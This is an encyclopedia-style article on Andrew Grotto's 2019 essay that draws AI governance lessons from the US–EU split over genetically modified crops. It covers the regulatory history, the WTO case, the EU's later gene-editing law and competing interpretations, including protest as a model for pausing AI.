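# Andrew Grotto's "Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance"

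## The essay, its author and its argument

*Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* is an essay by Andrew Grotto, a specialist in cybersecurity policy at Stanford University. UCLA School of Law published it in January 2019 through its AI PULSE project. Grotto draws lessons for AI governance from the political conflict over genetically modified food, which ended with different policies in the United States and the European Union. AI governance refers to the laws, standards and institutions through which societies try to steer artificial intelligence.

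A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a plant, animal or microbe whose genes scientists have altered by genetic engineering. In this conflict the term mostly meant food and feed crops. A common example is maize that makes its own insecticide using a gene from a soil bacterium. Such crops save farmers money on chemicals, but shoppers could not see the savings at the checkout, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Across Rubicon*. Farmers have planted GMOs since the mid-1990s. These crops now cover 75.4 million hectares in the United States, about twice the area of Germany, according to Plantae's *Global Differences in Regulation of Genetically Modified Crops*.

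The precautionary principle allows regulators to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have settled whether the harm is real. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics: Is the Precautionary Principle Helpful?* notes that people often trace it to the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. The governments at Rio agreed that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures. This fairly mild version removes one excuse for delay but leaves open how much evidence of harm a regulator needs and what the regulator should then do.

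Opponents of GMOs often wanted a stronger form of precaution. Carnegie Council's *Ethical Debate Simmers over GM Food* (2006) gives an example from a debate over whether hungry countries should refuse food aid that contained GMOs. Some critics favored caution because nobody could know the long-term effects of the altered crops or recall the crops once they had spread. On this view, a crop's promoters have to show that it is safe, so a government can refuse it without showing that it is dangerous.

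Grotto's subtitle is a pun on "cautionary tale," a story that warns against something. A "precautionary tale" could warn against too little precaution or too much, and the title alone does not make clear which.

### Grotto and the UCLA project

Grotto came to GMOs from a career in security and technology policy, according to CISAC's *Andrew Grotto*, his biography on the website of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. He was senior director for cybersecurity policy at the White House under Barack Obama and Donald Trump, a job that Lawfare's *Andrew J. Grotto* dates from late 2015 to May 2017. There he worked mostly on defending banks, power grids, elections and federal networks against hackers, but also on the national security side of AI and machine learning. Earlier he had advised the Secretary of Commerce on technology policy, worked for the Senate's intelligence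 committee, and written about nuclear weapons at a Washington think tank.

Grotto's interest in trade makes his choice of subject less surprising. When Stanford announced his appointment, he told CISAC that he had originally meant to become a law professor working on international trade, and he listed the governance of trade in information technology among his research plans. The GMO conflict was a trade dispute as well as a food scare. In 2006 the World Trade Organization told the European Union to end its de facto moratorium on GMOs. As a former official who had spent years on American competitiveness in technology, Grotto would have had reasons to wonder whether AI would face a similar conflict.

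The essay came out of "AI in Strategic Context", a workshop held in May 2018 by UCLA's Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE). Edward Parson and Richard Re oversaw the AI project, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, funded it (UCLA Law, 2019). The workshop produced seven papers. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, their introduction to the collection, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) say they asked contributors to write for policy readers as well as academics, and to speculate a little more than they would in front of scholarly peers. Grotto's essay is therefore a policy argument that uses a historical case, and it would be unfair to judge it by the standard of a historian's monograph.

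The editors, Parson and Re, also thought that research on AI's effects had concentrated on two extremes. Most of it dealt with applications already in use or about to be, on topics such as liability for self-driving car crashes, bias in sentencing software, and privacy. A smaller body of work dealt with existential risk, the possibility that a superintelligent system threatens human survival. Parson and Re wanted papers on the range between these, which they defined by the scale of what AI would do. AI might coordinate more of the economy than any single company does, take over parts of what legislatures and courts decide, or do things that no person or institution does at present. It would still be a technology that people largely develop and deploy, with no will of its own.

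A fight between governments over an entire technology fits that middle range well enough. It also bears on a problem that the editors took from older studies of technology. Early on, regulators can still change a technology's course, but they do not know what its effects will be. The effects become clearer later, but by then companies and users have an interest in keeping things as they are. Two large governments faced this problem with GMOs at roughly the same time.

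Two other workshop papers are closely related to Grotto's. Marchant argued that conventional regulation of AI was unlikely in the near term and proposed "soft law", meaning standards and codes that courts don't enforce. Osoba argued that different regions have different technical cultures around AI, which will continue to cause friction between their regulators. Grotto's essay presented a case in which such friction had already occurred.

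### A technology without a name

In the abstract of *Genetically Modified Organisms*, Grotto describes a technology without naming it. It has just reached the market after a long wait, and it may lengthen lives, transform production and reduce poverty. American public money and mostly American companies funded the research behind it. Most scientists and "policy elites" think it is safe, but some of its uses raise hard ethical questions, and a few commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause "planet-wide catastrophes". It has been a villain in science fiction for years, and policy makers know those stories too.

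Most readers in 2019 would have taken this as a description of AI if the essay had no title. The title reveals that the subject is genetically modified organisms, but the device still works because it prompts readers to check the description item by item and find that nearly all of it applies to both technologies.

This resemblance proves less than it first seems to. The description is general enough that nuclear power in the 1950s would fit most of it, and the politics of nuclear power later took different courses in France and Germany. Such a general resemblance is a reason to look at the GMO case, but it is no evidence that AI will follow the same course.

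The point about safety is the most important. In Grotto's account, experts were mostly reassuring about GMOs, but conflict broke out anyway. A government that expected scientific agreement to settle the matter would have been wrong, at least in Europe. With AI, experts did not even agree. Parson and colleagues, publishing within weeks of Grotto, reported that expert opinion varied widely on how likely extreme advances were and when they might come.

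### One technology, two outcomes

Parson and colleagues summarize the essay in a single sentence. They write that Grotto draws "concrete lessons" for AI from the GMO conflict, relying in particular on the difference between the American and European outcomes. John Stuart Mill called this way of reasoning the method of difference. An investigator takes two cases that are alike in some important respect but ended differently, and looks for what else differed between them.

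American and European regulators faced the same kinds of seed, often from the same companies, and could read the same scientific papers. Yet American rules came to depend on the traits of the product, and European rules on the technique breeders used to make it. The technology's properties alone therefore cannot explain either set of rules. Some of the explanation has to lie with voters, farmers, agencies, courts and trade interests. The editors likewise held that the effects of any technology on society result from how people develop and use it, so nobody can assess them by studying the technology alone.

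That result rules out forecasts in which AI's powers and dangers alone determine how governments will treat it. It also means that decisions by particular people at particular moments may have mattered, which is presumably why anyone would look to the GMO conflict for advice.

Two cases alone cannot show which of their differences explains the outcome. Suppose the United States and the European Union differed in five relevant ways: public trust in food regulators, the structure of farming, the home country of the seed companies, the legal powers of agencies, and the strength of environmental parties. Any one of these, or any combination, could account for the split, which makes 31 explanations that fit the two observations equally well. Kenneally and O'Farrell (2026), in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation*, attribute the difference to public attitudes and policy priorities.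 Both explanations are broad, and the comparison alone gives no way to weigh one against the other.

The comparison has other problems. The two cases were not independent, since American exporters wanted to sell to Europe and each side was partly reacting to the other. GMOs are also a famous example because the United States and the European Union disagreed over them. A technology on which they quietly agreed might offer quite different lessons, but such cases get little attention. Finally, Kenneally and O'Farrell find that the two systems have adopted similar elements and grown closer over time, so the size of the gap to be explained depends on the year in which one measures it.

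The comparison is still useful. An investigator can rule out many of the 31 explanations by tracing who made each decision, under what pressure and with what evidence. Adding a second technology also helps. If a country regulated GMOs loosely and embryonic stem cells strictly, its general attitude to caution would poorly explain its GMO policy.

### The lessons and their readers

This account of the essay relies on the abstract and the editors' summary, which do not list Grotto's lessons or his reasons for them. They do show that readers can expect practical advice about governing AI, drawn from a case in which broad expert confidence did not lead to a common policy.

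*Advanced AI governance* (2023), a long literature review of the field, dates the essay to 24 January 2019 and cites it in a catalogue of historical cases that may show how societies will react to AI. The catalogue has separate entries for accidents such as the Three Mile Island reactor meltdown and for industry's influence on policy. Grotto's essay is the only source under "Regulatory backlash and path dependency". Backlash here means a hostile political reaction to a technology, and path dependency means that early choices become hard to reverse. The label is the reviewer's, so it gives some idea of how specialists have read the essay but is weak evidence for what Grotto himself stressed.

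The essay has had a modest readership, at least on eScholarship, the University of California's online repository. It received about 24 requests there from January to April 2025, ranking 14th of the 18 papers in the AI PULSE series, according to eScholarship's *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)*. Marchant's paper on soft law received about 557. These figures exclude readers on the project's own website.

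## How the United States and the European Union split over GMOs

In the 1980s, officials in Washington and Brussels had similar debates over how to regulate GMOs, but opposite sides won. In Washington, the White House science office, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) favored product-based regulation. A modified tomato would face the same rules as any other tomato unless it had a trait that made it riskier. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favored process-based regulation, which would subject GMOs to new risk assessments because of how they were made. In 1984 the White House moved the question to a cabinet working group that met behind closed doors, and in 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. Under this framework, the three agencies divided the work and relied on existing laws.

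The environment department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted Directive 90/220 and chose a process-based approach over the strong objections of the Commission's science department. The directive, which member governments adopted in 1990, required official consent for every GMO. A company applied to one country with an assessment of the environmental risks. If that country wanted to allow sales, any other country could object, and the governments then voted. Even after an approval, a country could provisionally ban the product at home if it had reason to think the product was dangerous.

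The gap was small at first. In *France, the United States, and the Biotechnology Dispute* (2001), Vogel and Cadot note that European regulators assessed risk by much the same methods as American ones, and that nobody intended the European regime to be stricter. It became stricter later, for political reasons. But the directive gave many more people a chance to refuse a product. In 1994 the FDA decided that the Flavr Savr, a tomato engineered to soften slowly, was as safe as ordinary tomatoes. After that, the United States didn't require a full review or a special label for foods merely because they were genetically modified. In the same year a company applied through Britain to sell modified oilseed rape across the EU. Enough governments voted in favor in February 1995, but Denmark and Austria objected, a dispute over labels followed, and the company had to wait until mid-1997.

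### Soybeans, maize and mad cow disease

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, had been spreading through British cattle since the 1980s. British ministers insisted that the beef was safe, and the European Commission accepted their assurances. The veterinary committee that advised the Commission had a British chairman and mostly shared the views of the British agriculture ministry. In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, probably through exposure to BSE.

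American ships brought the first modified soybeans to Europe that autumn. The beans made up only about 2 percent of the US harvest and the EU had approved them, but exporters mixed them with ordinary beans without labeling the mixture, so European buyers could not avoid them. Retailers demanded separate shipments, and the German arm of Unilever canceled an order for 650,000 metric tons. In December the Commission also approved an insect-resistant maize, though France was the only member government that had voted for it, according to Vogel and Cadot.

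European shoppers first encountered GMOs a few months after learning that official assurances about beef had been wrong. GMOs offered them no visible savings, and refusing a product can be rational for someone who sees a small unknown risk and no benefit.

Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth campaigned against the crops, and British newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein food". Monsanto, the American company behind the soybeans, spent $1.6 million on advertisements in Britain and France in 1998. The share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GMOs rose from 44 percent before the advertisements to 51 percent afterwards. The advertisements did not prevent the rise, but they may not have caused it either, since press coverage was hostile in the same months.

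Supermarkets then began taking modified food off their shelves, which no government had done. Iceland, a British frozen food chain, removed modified soy from its own products, and Sainsbury's and others followed. British retailers also agreed on a joint standard for buying food free of GMOs. In January 2000 the EU began to require labels on food with more than 1 percent modified content, but by then shops sold hardly any such food.

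Nothing comparable happened in American shops. By late 1999, about 60 percent of the food in grocery stores was made with modified crops, but that August only a third of Americans knew that supermarkets sold any. Many Americans were unaware of GMOs rather than accepting of them. In a January 1999 poll, 81 percent favored mandatory labels.

### A moratorium without a law

France changed the balance among European governments. Vogel and Cadot recount that in the early 1990s it was one of the technology's strongest supporters in the EU. A coalition of Socialists and Greens took office in 1997 and at first went further than its conservative predecessor by clearing one company's maize for planting and announcing that it would clear two more. Greenpeace took the matter to France's highest administrative court, which decided in September 1998 to open a case because it thought the scientific review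 of health risks had been insufficient. In June 1999 the environment minister, Dominique Voynet, joined Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in demanding mandatory labels and a halt to new approvals until the EU agreed on a labeling scheme.

The voting rules allowed five of the fifteen governments to block approvals. An approval needed 62 of the 87 weighted votes, so 26 votes could block it, and the five had 30. The Commission had some legal power to approve an application despite a deadlock, but for several years it left applications pending. This was the de facto moratorium. People date it differently because no legislature passed it and no official text set its start or end. Approvals stopped in 1998 and resumed in 2004.

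Two EU regulations of September 2003 made the restart possible. Sellers must label food that contains or is made from GMOs, unless the modified share of an ingredient is no more than 0.9 percent and its presence is accidental or unavoidable. Companies must also pass records down the supply chain so that officials can trace a product to its source. Refined soybean oil made from modified beans needs a label, but laboratories often find no modified DNA in it, so officials can tell which beans it came from only by checking the records. Meat and milk from animals that ate modified feed need no label.

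### The case at the World Trade Organization

The United States and Canada began a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 May 2003, and Argentina joined a day later. According to the WTO's summary, reproduced in the US trade representative's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, they challenged a general moratorium in place since October 1998, delays to 27 products, and bans that some member states kept on products the EU had already approved. They relied mainly on the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty that requires countries to base food-safety barriers to trade on risk assessment. American officials were also thinking about other markets. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that the United States told the panel that Europe's example had led some developing countries to restrict GMOs.

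The EU's lawyers categorically denied that any moratorium existed. In September 2006 the panel found that one had been in effect from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was established. It ruled that the EU had broken its duty to complete approval procedures without undue delay, both in general and for 24 of the 27 products.

The complainants lost their broader claim that Europe had imposed these delays without a proper risk assessment. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the panel reasoned that the moratorium was not itself a health measure. The EU had put off deciding how much risk to accept, so the treaty's rules on justifying a health measure did not apply to the delay.

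The panel treated the national bans differently because a ban is a decision. The SPS Agreement allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, which is the treaty's closest equivalent to a precautionary principle. The panel saw no sign that the evidence on these products was insufficient, so it applied the ordinary test. Every ban failed because none was based on an adequate risk assessment.

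The panel did not decide whether GMOs are safe or whether they count as the same goods as conventional crops. It also did not examine whether the EU may require approval before sale. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, an advocacy briefing on the interim ruling, emphasizes that the complainants never raised that point. The new labeling regulations came too late to be part of the case.

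The victory was therefore narrow, and the United States got little from it. The EU had a year to comply and then got an extension. In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate against European exports, the EU objected, and in February both sides agreed to suspend the arbitration. The US trade representative's website still lists the case as "pending". By December 2010 the EU had authorized 34 GMOs since the panel's creation, according to the WTO (2010), but American officials complained that it had approved none since August.

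Faster approvals could not have brought the products back to European shops. Supermarkets had chosen to drop them, and trade law does not require private companies to stock any product. Most of the approvals covered imports, not planting. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did. The trade survived mainly in uses that shoppers could not see, such as the large amounts of imported modified soy that European livestock eat.

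### Explanations of the split

The precautionary principle, the usual explanation for the split, explains less than one might expect. American law contained precaution too. Vogel and Cadot cite a 1977 statement by Congress that the EPA should assess risks "rather than wait for proof of actual harm". The five governments did appeal to precaution in 1999, but they tied the end of their moratorium to new labeling rules, which give shoppers a choice and may restore some trust but do not make a dangerous food safe. At the WTO the EU did not defend the moratorium as a precaution, though this may have been only a legal tactic. The member states' bans depended more heavily on the principle. It gave governments a respectable reason for delay, but it does not explain why they wanted to delay in 1999 and not in 1995.

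American officials suspected protectionism. The trade figures made this plausible: the US share of European maize imports fell from 86 percent in 1995 to 12 percent in 1999. But the people whom protection would have helped did not ask for it. France's main farmers' union and its seed industry were mildly in favor of GMOs throughout. In 1996 the French government allowed sales of modified maize and banned its cultivation, which is the reverse of what a protectionist would do. Europe grew very little soy, so there was hardly a domestic crop to protect, and European seed companies such as Novartis lost sales as well. (Vogel held a professorship named after Novartis when he and Cadot made this case, but the votes and the positions of the farm groups are on public record.)

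Commercial interest did matter in other ways. Europe already paid to limit its farm surpluses, so higher yields had little appeal, and Vogel and Cadot concede that the losses were easier to ignore when the companies losing most were foreign. Commercial interest also explains American policy better than European policy, since the White House and the Department of Agriculture openly wanted a new industry to grow. Supermarkets were following their commercial interest too when they competed for worried customers.

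Another explanation is cultural. Europeans supposedly care more about natural food and think of farmland as countryside, while Americans think of it as an industrial site. Opinion already differed in 1995, before the worst of the BSE crisis, when a survey found that 21 percent of Americans called genetic engineering a serious health hazard, compared with 85 percent of Swedes and 57 percent of Germans. But the figure was only 38 percent in France and 39 percent in Britain, so opinion varied about as much within Europe as between Europe and the United States. Lasting attitudes also do not easily explain changes in policy. Until the mid-1980s, American rules on health and the environment were usually stricter than European ones, and American regulators were slower than British or German regulators to approve new drugs. France went from supporting GMOs to blocking them in about three years.

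Vogel and Cadot themselves attribute the split to a shift in European risk politics after regulators failed. They point to BSE and to a French scandal over HIV-contaminated blood, which led to criminal prosecutions of senior officials, some of whom went to jail. In both cases officials had given empty reassurances while evidence of danger mounted. Politicians who had seen this did not want to be the next to vouch for a product's safety.

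This explanation fits the timing best, and it fits France, whose votes the blocking group needed. But the BSE crisis of 1996 cannot have caused the process-based directive, which dates from 1990. Britain, where BSE did the most damage, also did not join the five. Its government went on supporting GMOs while its shoppers and supermarkets turned against them. The scandals therefore seem to have worked through shops in Britain, and in France through the courts and a coalition government that included Greens. They could stop approvals across the EU only because the 1990 directive had already given each government a say over every product. If the Commission's science department had won its argument in the 1980s, the same public anger might have driven GMOs from the shelves without producing a moratorium.

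### Partial convergence

The two systems have since moved toward each other. A law that Congress passed in 2016 requires American sellers to disclose "bioengineered" food, and compliance became mandatory in 2022. The rules are looser than Europe's, allowing up to 5 percent unintended modified content in an ingredient and letting companies use a scannable code instead of words. Although the United States bases its regulation on the product, the label now depends partly on how breeders made the food, because the law covers only changes that conventional breeding could not have produced and that do not occur in nature.

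The EU started from the opposite position but has adopted nearly the same test. New genomic techniques, its term for gene editing and similar methods, can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without adding genes from an unrelated species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with such new methods fall under the GMO rules. This put a heavy burden on breeders, because an EU approval often costs several tens of millions of euros, which in practice only large multinationals can pay, according to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (2026). The ruling was also hard to enforce, because it depended on how a plant was made, and laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from one with a natural mutation.

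On 17 June 2026, the EU adopted a new law on gene-edited plants. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July and will apply from 17 July 2028, with the old rules continuing until then. *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, they treat the plants like conventional ones. All other edited plants belong to category 2 and stay under the GMO rules, with some adjustments.

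The Parliament's announcement, reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, called this a shift toward judging plants by their final genetic makeup rather than by how breeders made them, which is only partly true. A plant with a gene from an unrelated species remains a GMO however harmless its traits are. The law also bars from category 1 any plant that breeders have edited to tolerate weedkillers or to produce a known insecticide. The soybeans and maize that reached Europe in 1996 had these traits, so the new law does not loosen the rules for the crops that started the conflict.

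In September 2026 the EU courts listed two challenges to the new rules, one by Slovakia and one by a group of German organic plant breeders, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by the campaign group GMWatch. ARGE Gentechnik-frei, an Austrian trade body for GMO-free food, welcomed the Slovak suit in *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026). It objects that category 1 products will be exempt from labeling and traceability, so consumers will lose their freedom to choose. Labels were also the main demand of the five governments in 1999.

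The wider public seems to worry more about other things. In a spring 2025 poll for the EU's food safety agency, Europeans given a list of possible food concerns most often chose pesticide residues, at 39 percent, followed by drug residues in meat, additives, microplastics and food poisoning (EFSA, *Food Safety in the EU*, 2025). GMOs were not in the top five, and 32 percent of people chose the fifth concern. Because the poll ranked concerns, it doesn't show whether someone who picked pesticides would now buy bread made from modified wheat.

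## Rival readings of the GMO conflict

People who study the GMO conflict for its lessons disagree about who made the mistake. Some blame the companies, some blame European regulators, and others think the public was right to object. A few admire the protesters' tactics and want to copy them. None of them was responding to Grotto, and nobody appears to have published a reply to his essay.

### Companies that lost public trust

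In the summer of 1996, British shops sold tomato paste labelled as made from "genetically altered" tomatoes. The law did not require the label, but Zeneca, the company behind the paste, treated genetic engineering as a selling point and had courted journalists and food companies. The paste outsold all its competitors that summer, only months after the BSE announcement.

Mohorčich (2018) tells this story in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us...?*, written for the Sentience Institute, a research group that wanted to know how lab-grown meat might win acceptance. Monsanto behaved very differently. Simon Best, who ran Zeneca's biotech projects, warned Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, that shipping soybeans to Europe unannounced would be "a huge disaster". Shapiro replied that his people had talked to the right government officials in every country. They had, and the EU approved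 the beans, but the approval meant little to shoppers because they had just lost trust in officials over beef.

The structure of the food trade made this mistake damaging. After twenty years of mergers, a few large supermarket chains dominated European food retailing and competed on quality, so each was afraid of losing customers and strong enough to dictate to its suppliers. Monsanto needed the food processors, but they could buy ordinary beans elsewhere. Mohorčich concludes that developers do better to win over the businesses between them and the public, and to promote a product's benefits instead of endlessly rebutting fears. Good intentions do not help much. Many of Monsanto's researchers saw themselves as environmentalists who would free farming from chemicals, and were incredulous when other environmentalists attacked them.

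Paarlberg, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *The uptake of new crop science*, compare GMOs with the seeds of the Green Revolution, the high-yielding wheat and rice that spread across Asia in the 1960s and 1970s. They list six conditions that help new seeds to spread:

- People agree that food production urgently needs to rise.
- Farmers see an immediate benefit.
- The public trusts the suppliers.
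- Nobody has new worries about eating the food.
- Environmental groups do not organize against it.
- There is no simple test for the altered genes.

The Green Revolution seeds met all six. GMOs met only the one about farmers.

Trust differed between the Green Revolution and GMOs. In 1966 a nonprofit institute gave Filipino farmers its new rice seed for free, while Monsanto patented its seeds and sued farmers it suspected of infringement. But Monsanto would still have faced most of the other obstacles if it had been humbler. India feared famine in the 1960s, whereas real food prices fell by 60 percent between 1975 and 2000. Greenpeace did not exist when the Green Revolution began. Anyone can detect the proteins in a GMO crop with a test strip that costs a few dollars.

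Six differences between two cases also leave a great many possible explanations, just as the comparison between America and Europe does. Paarlberg and colleagues do at least make a prediction that could fail. Gene-edited crops meet three of the six conditions, so they should spread faster than GMOs and more slowly than the Green Revolution seeds. The EU's new law on edited plants is consistent with this. (Two of the six authors work for organizations with a stake in the matter: the Indian seed company Mahyco, and ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops.)

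### Precaution as the mistake

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who later wrote the UCLA workshop's paper on soft law, thinks regulators should never have treated GMOs as a special category. In *Lessons for New Technologies*, Marchant (2008) points out that breeders can make a crop tolerate weedkiller by genetic engineering, or by using chemicals or radiation to cause mutations. The United States and the EU regulate the engineered crop closely and largely ignore the mutated one, although engineering changes the genes more precisely. The US National Research Council concluded in 2002 that engineering posed no new categories of risk. The EU's scientific advisers thought in 2001 that the precision and the extra scrutiny probably made engineered crops safer than conventional ones.

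Marchant complains that the precautionary principle is so vague that officials can use it against whatever is unpopular. Norway banned corn flakes with added vitamins, and Denmark banned cranberry drinks with added vitamin C, until courts overturned the bans. Zambia's president cited the principle when he refused American food aid containing modified maize during a famine. (Marchant mistakenly names the country as Zaire.) CAST, an American council for agricultural science, concedes in a 2013 paper that the principle may be the most significant new idea in environmental policy in 25 years, but says it may also be "the most reckless, arbitrary, and ill-advised".

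Marchant also worries about stigma. Dozens of people reported breathing injuries after using Magic Nano, a German bathroom cleaner, and some organizations called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology. Within days the German government announced that the product contained no nanotechnology. Public concern vanished, although the injuries that had put people in hospital were no less serious.

He proposes that governments reject the precautionary principle, that American law forbid discrimination against products because of how they were made, and that a voluntary government program certify safety testing. In 2008 he already listed AI among the technologies that might suffer the same treatment as GMOs.

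Val Giddings writes in *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation in Biotech Policy* (2022), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that European rules made field trials almost impossible, academic laboratories gave up, and companies moved most of their work to the Americas. Europe became the world's largest importer of the genetically modified crops it would not grow, until China overtook it. Giddings also runs a consultancy that advises governments and industry on regulatory compliance.

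Regulation was only one cause of the decline. Harrison (2023), in *Go Mobilize?*, a study of anti-GMO protest, reports that European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Activists were destroying trial fields in those years, and a wheat trial in Britain needed an extra £180,000 of security. Marchant's rule against discrimination might have prevented the moratorium, but it would not have stopped the activists or the supermarkets.

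### Uncertainty that officials treated as safety

Critics of the technology think Europeans learned the right lesson from BSE about how officials handle danger. Andy Stirling, Dominic Glover and Erik Millstone, of the University of Sussex, make this case in *Regulating Genetic Engineering* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), a reply to two authors who wanted lighter rules. They estimate that removing BSE from British cattle and their feed in time would have cost about £20 million. Failing to do so cost the government more than £20 billion, and 177 Britons had died of the human form of the disease by June 2014. If the government had spent the £20 million, nobody would have seen evidence that the money was well spent.

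On those figures, the spending would have been worthwhile if the chance of disaster was more than one in a thousand. Officials without good evidence either way could not have known it was lower. Stirling and colleagues distinguish risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for doing so. They accuse supporters of genetic engineering of presenting uncertainty as if it were a small risk. In their view, precaution can be compatible with innovation, because regulation can also steer a technology toward safer and more useful products.

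They also object that seed companies called their products radically new when applying for patents but nothing special when regulators asked about safety. These claims are less contradictory than they sound, since a new technique can yield products that are no more dangerous than old ones. Still, a company that seeks special protection for a product because it is new should expect the public to want it examined more closely.

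The obvious weakness of the BSE arithmetic is that it comes from an alarm that turned out to be real. Regulators face many alarms without knowing which are real, and blocking a whole class of crops costs far more than £20 million. Stirling and colleagues are less convincing when they deny that scientists agree about safety. They cite a statement with more than 300 signatures, which shows that dissenters exist but not that they are numerous. Paarlberg and colleagues say that by 2004 science academies, including European ones, had rejected the main environmental fears. But the argument about uncertainty doesn't depend on GMOs being dangerous, because the public could have been right to demand more testing in 1996 even if the later results were reassuring.

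Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace the problem to a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California. About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, agreed on safety measures that would let scientists resume some genetic engineering experiments they had voluntarily paused. The biochemist Paul Berg, who organized the meeting, thought it succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that technical experts could address. Critics object to this narrow focus because it left out commercial and ethical questions, and they note that the public learned of the result only afterwards. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, the participants, many of whom had organized the original conferences, agreed that the model no longer worked. The GMO controversy had shown that assurances about containment did not answer people's other concerns.

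In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an AI conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan think it repeated the original error by letting a selected group of experts and entrepreneurs set the terms of debate. They also say the process strengthened industry's control over AI governance. This second claim is harder to reconcile with the institute's open letter of March 2023, in which it asked companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. But the institute wanted AI laboratories and experts to use that time to write safety protocols, so the wider public would still have had little say.

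### Protest as a model for pausing AI

Charlie Harrison wanted to know whether protest could pause American AI development within about five years. He wrote *Go Mobilize?* during a summer research project in 2023, after reading the literature on GMOs for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. He discloses that he had taken part in AI protests.

Harrison was interested in GMOs because they had caused no disaster and powerful companies expected large profits from them, yet Europe stopped approving them. He found no anti-GMO protests from the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups made the news by occupying Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes, or by protesting naked at the World Food Summit. Activists had been organizing since the 1980s, so they were ready when BSE, the first soybean shipments and the cloning of Dolly the sheep attracted public attention.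 Harrison calls these "trigger events", which do not have to involve any harm from the technology itself.

He advises campaigners to talk less about the probability of extinction and more about injustice, such as a few executives making a decision for all of humanity. Anti-GMO protesters had a clear villain in Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan". He also suggests an alliance with artists who object to AI companies' use of their work, and advises against sabotaging chip supplies. But he expected a pause to be difficult. Anti-GMO protesters had allies in government, including Green parties, while in 2023 he knew of no party in power that wanted to pause AI. He thought this outweighed the reasons for optimism.

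*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023), a broader comparison of protest movements, estimates that protests made the European moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. A commenter pointed out that Harrison's original method overstated the effect because it treated the moratorium as certain once the protests had happened. Harrison changed the definition to compare the probability of a moratorium with and without protests, but the estimate is still a personal judgment.

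The history better supports some of the activists' quieter work. Mohorčich recounts that Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied scientific papers and introduced scientists to regulators in sympathetic countries, who then asked for more data and slowed approvals. Greenpeace's case before France's highest administrative court also depended on whether the scientific review had been adequate. Harrison tells AI protesters to play down technical arguments about risk like these. Talk of injustice may well recruit more people, but it was the technical arguments that slowed approvals.

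Both studies appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers thought the anti-GMO protesters had been wrong. One complained that *Go Mobilize?* never mentioned that nearly everyone with technical knowledge thinks overregulating these crops is a mistake. Harrison agreed that Europe had overregulated GMOs and said he should have stated the scientific consensus on their safety. He had asked whether protest works, not whether it was justified, and he found worries about AI more credible than worries about GMOs. Another commenter suggested counting how often protest movements turn out to be right. Harrison replied that many AI researchers were protesting, so the scientists who built the atomic bomb and then warned about it might be a closer comparison than Greenpeace. Geoffrey Miller, who favors an AI pause and supports GMOs, argued that campaigners can learn tactics even from a movement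 with misguided goals.

Another commenter feared that protest might lead politicians to restrict useful AI just to calm the public, when they needed to understand the technical reasons for alarm and listen to scientists. The commenter also doubted that earlier movements had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. Harrison answered that actual spending matters more than potential spending, and that AI lobbying probably cost no more than biotech lobbying had. American biotech companies spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. The commenter then cited $957 million for American technology lobbying in 2023 alone, though only part of that concerned AI. Harrison's comparison was therefore doubtful even when he made it.

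### What the disagreements turn on

Europeans were less afraid of genetically engineered medicines than of genetically modified food. Support for medical biotechnology ran about 30 points higher than support for the food in both Europe and the United States. Between 1996 and 1999, European opposition to the food rose by about 25 points and opposition to the medicines by about 2.5, according to surveys that Mohorčich cites. This counts against Marchant's picture of a public frightened by unfamiliar science, because people who rejected GMOs out of a misunderstanding of genetics should have feared the medicines just as much. It doesn't show that people were judging institutions instead, because patients choose their medicines and can see the benefit, while shoppers couldn't tell which soy was modified and saw no benefit from it.

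Other evidence points more directly to institutions. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether to regulate a DNA laboratory at Harvard. The councillors soon gave up on the technical questions and acted partly because they thought scientists had done too little to involve the public. In a 2001 American poll, 29 percent of people called modified food safe. The figure was 47 percent after pollsters said that more than half of grocery products were made with some form of biotechnology. Many Americans apparently assumed that food on sale must be safe, which Europeans had less reason to assume after BSE.

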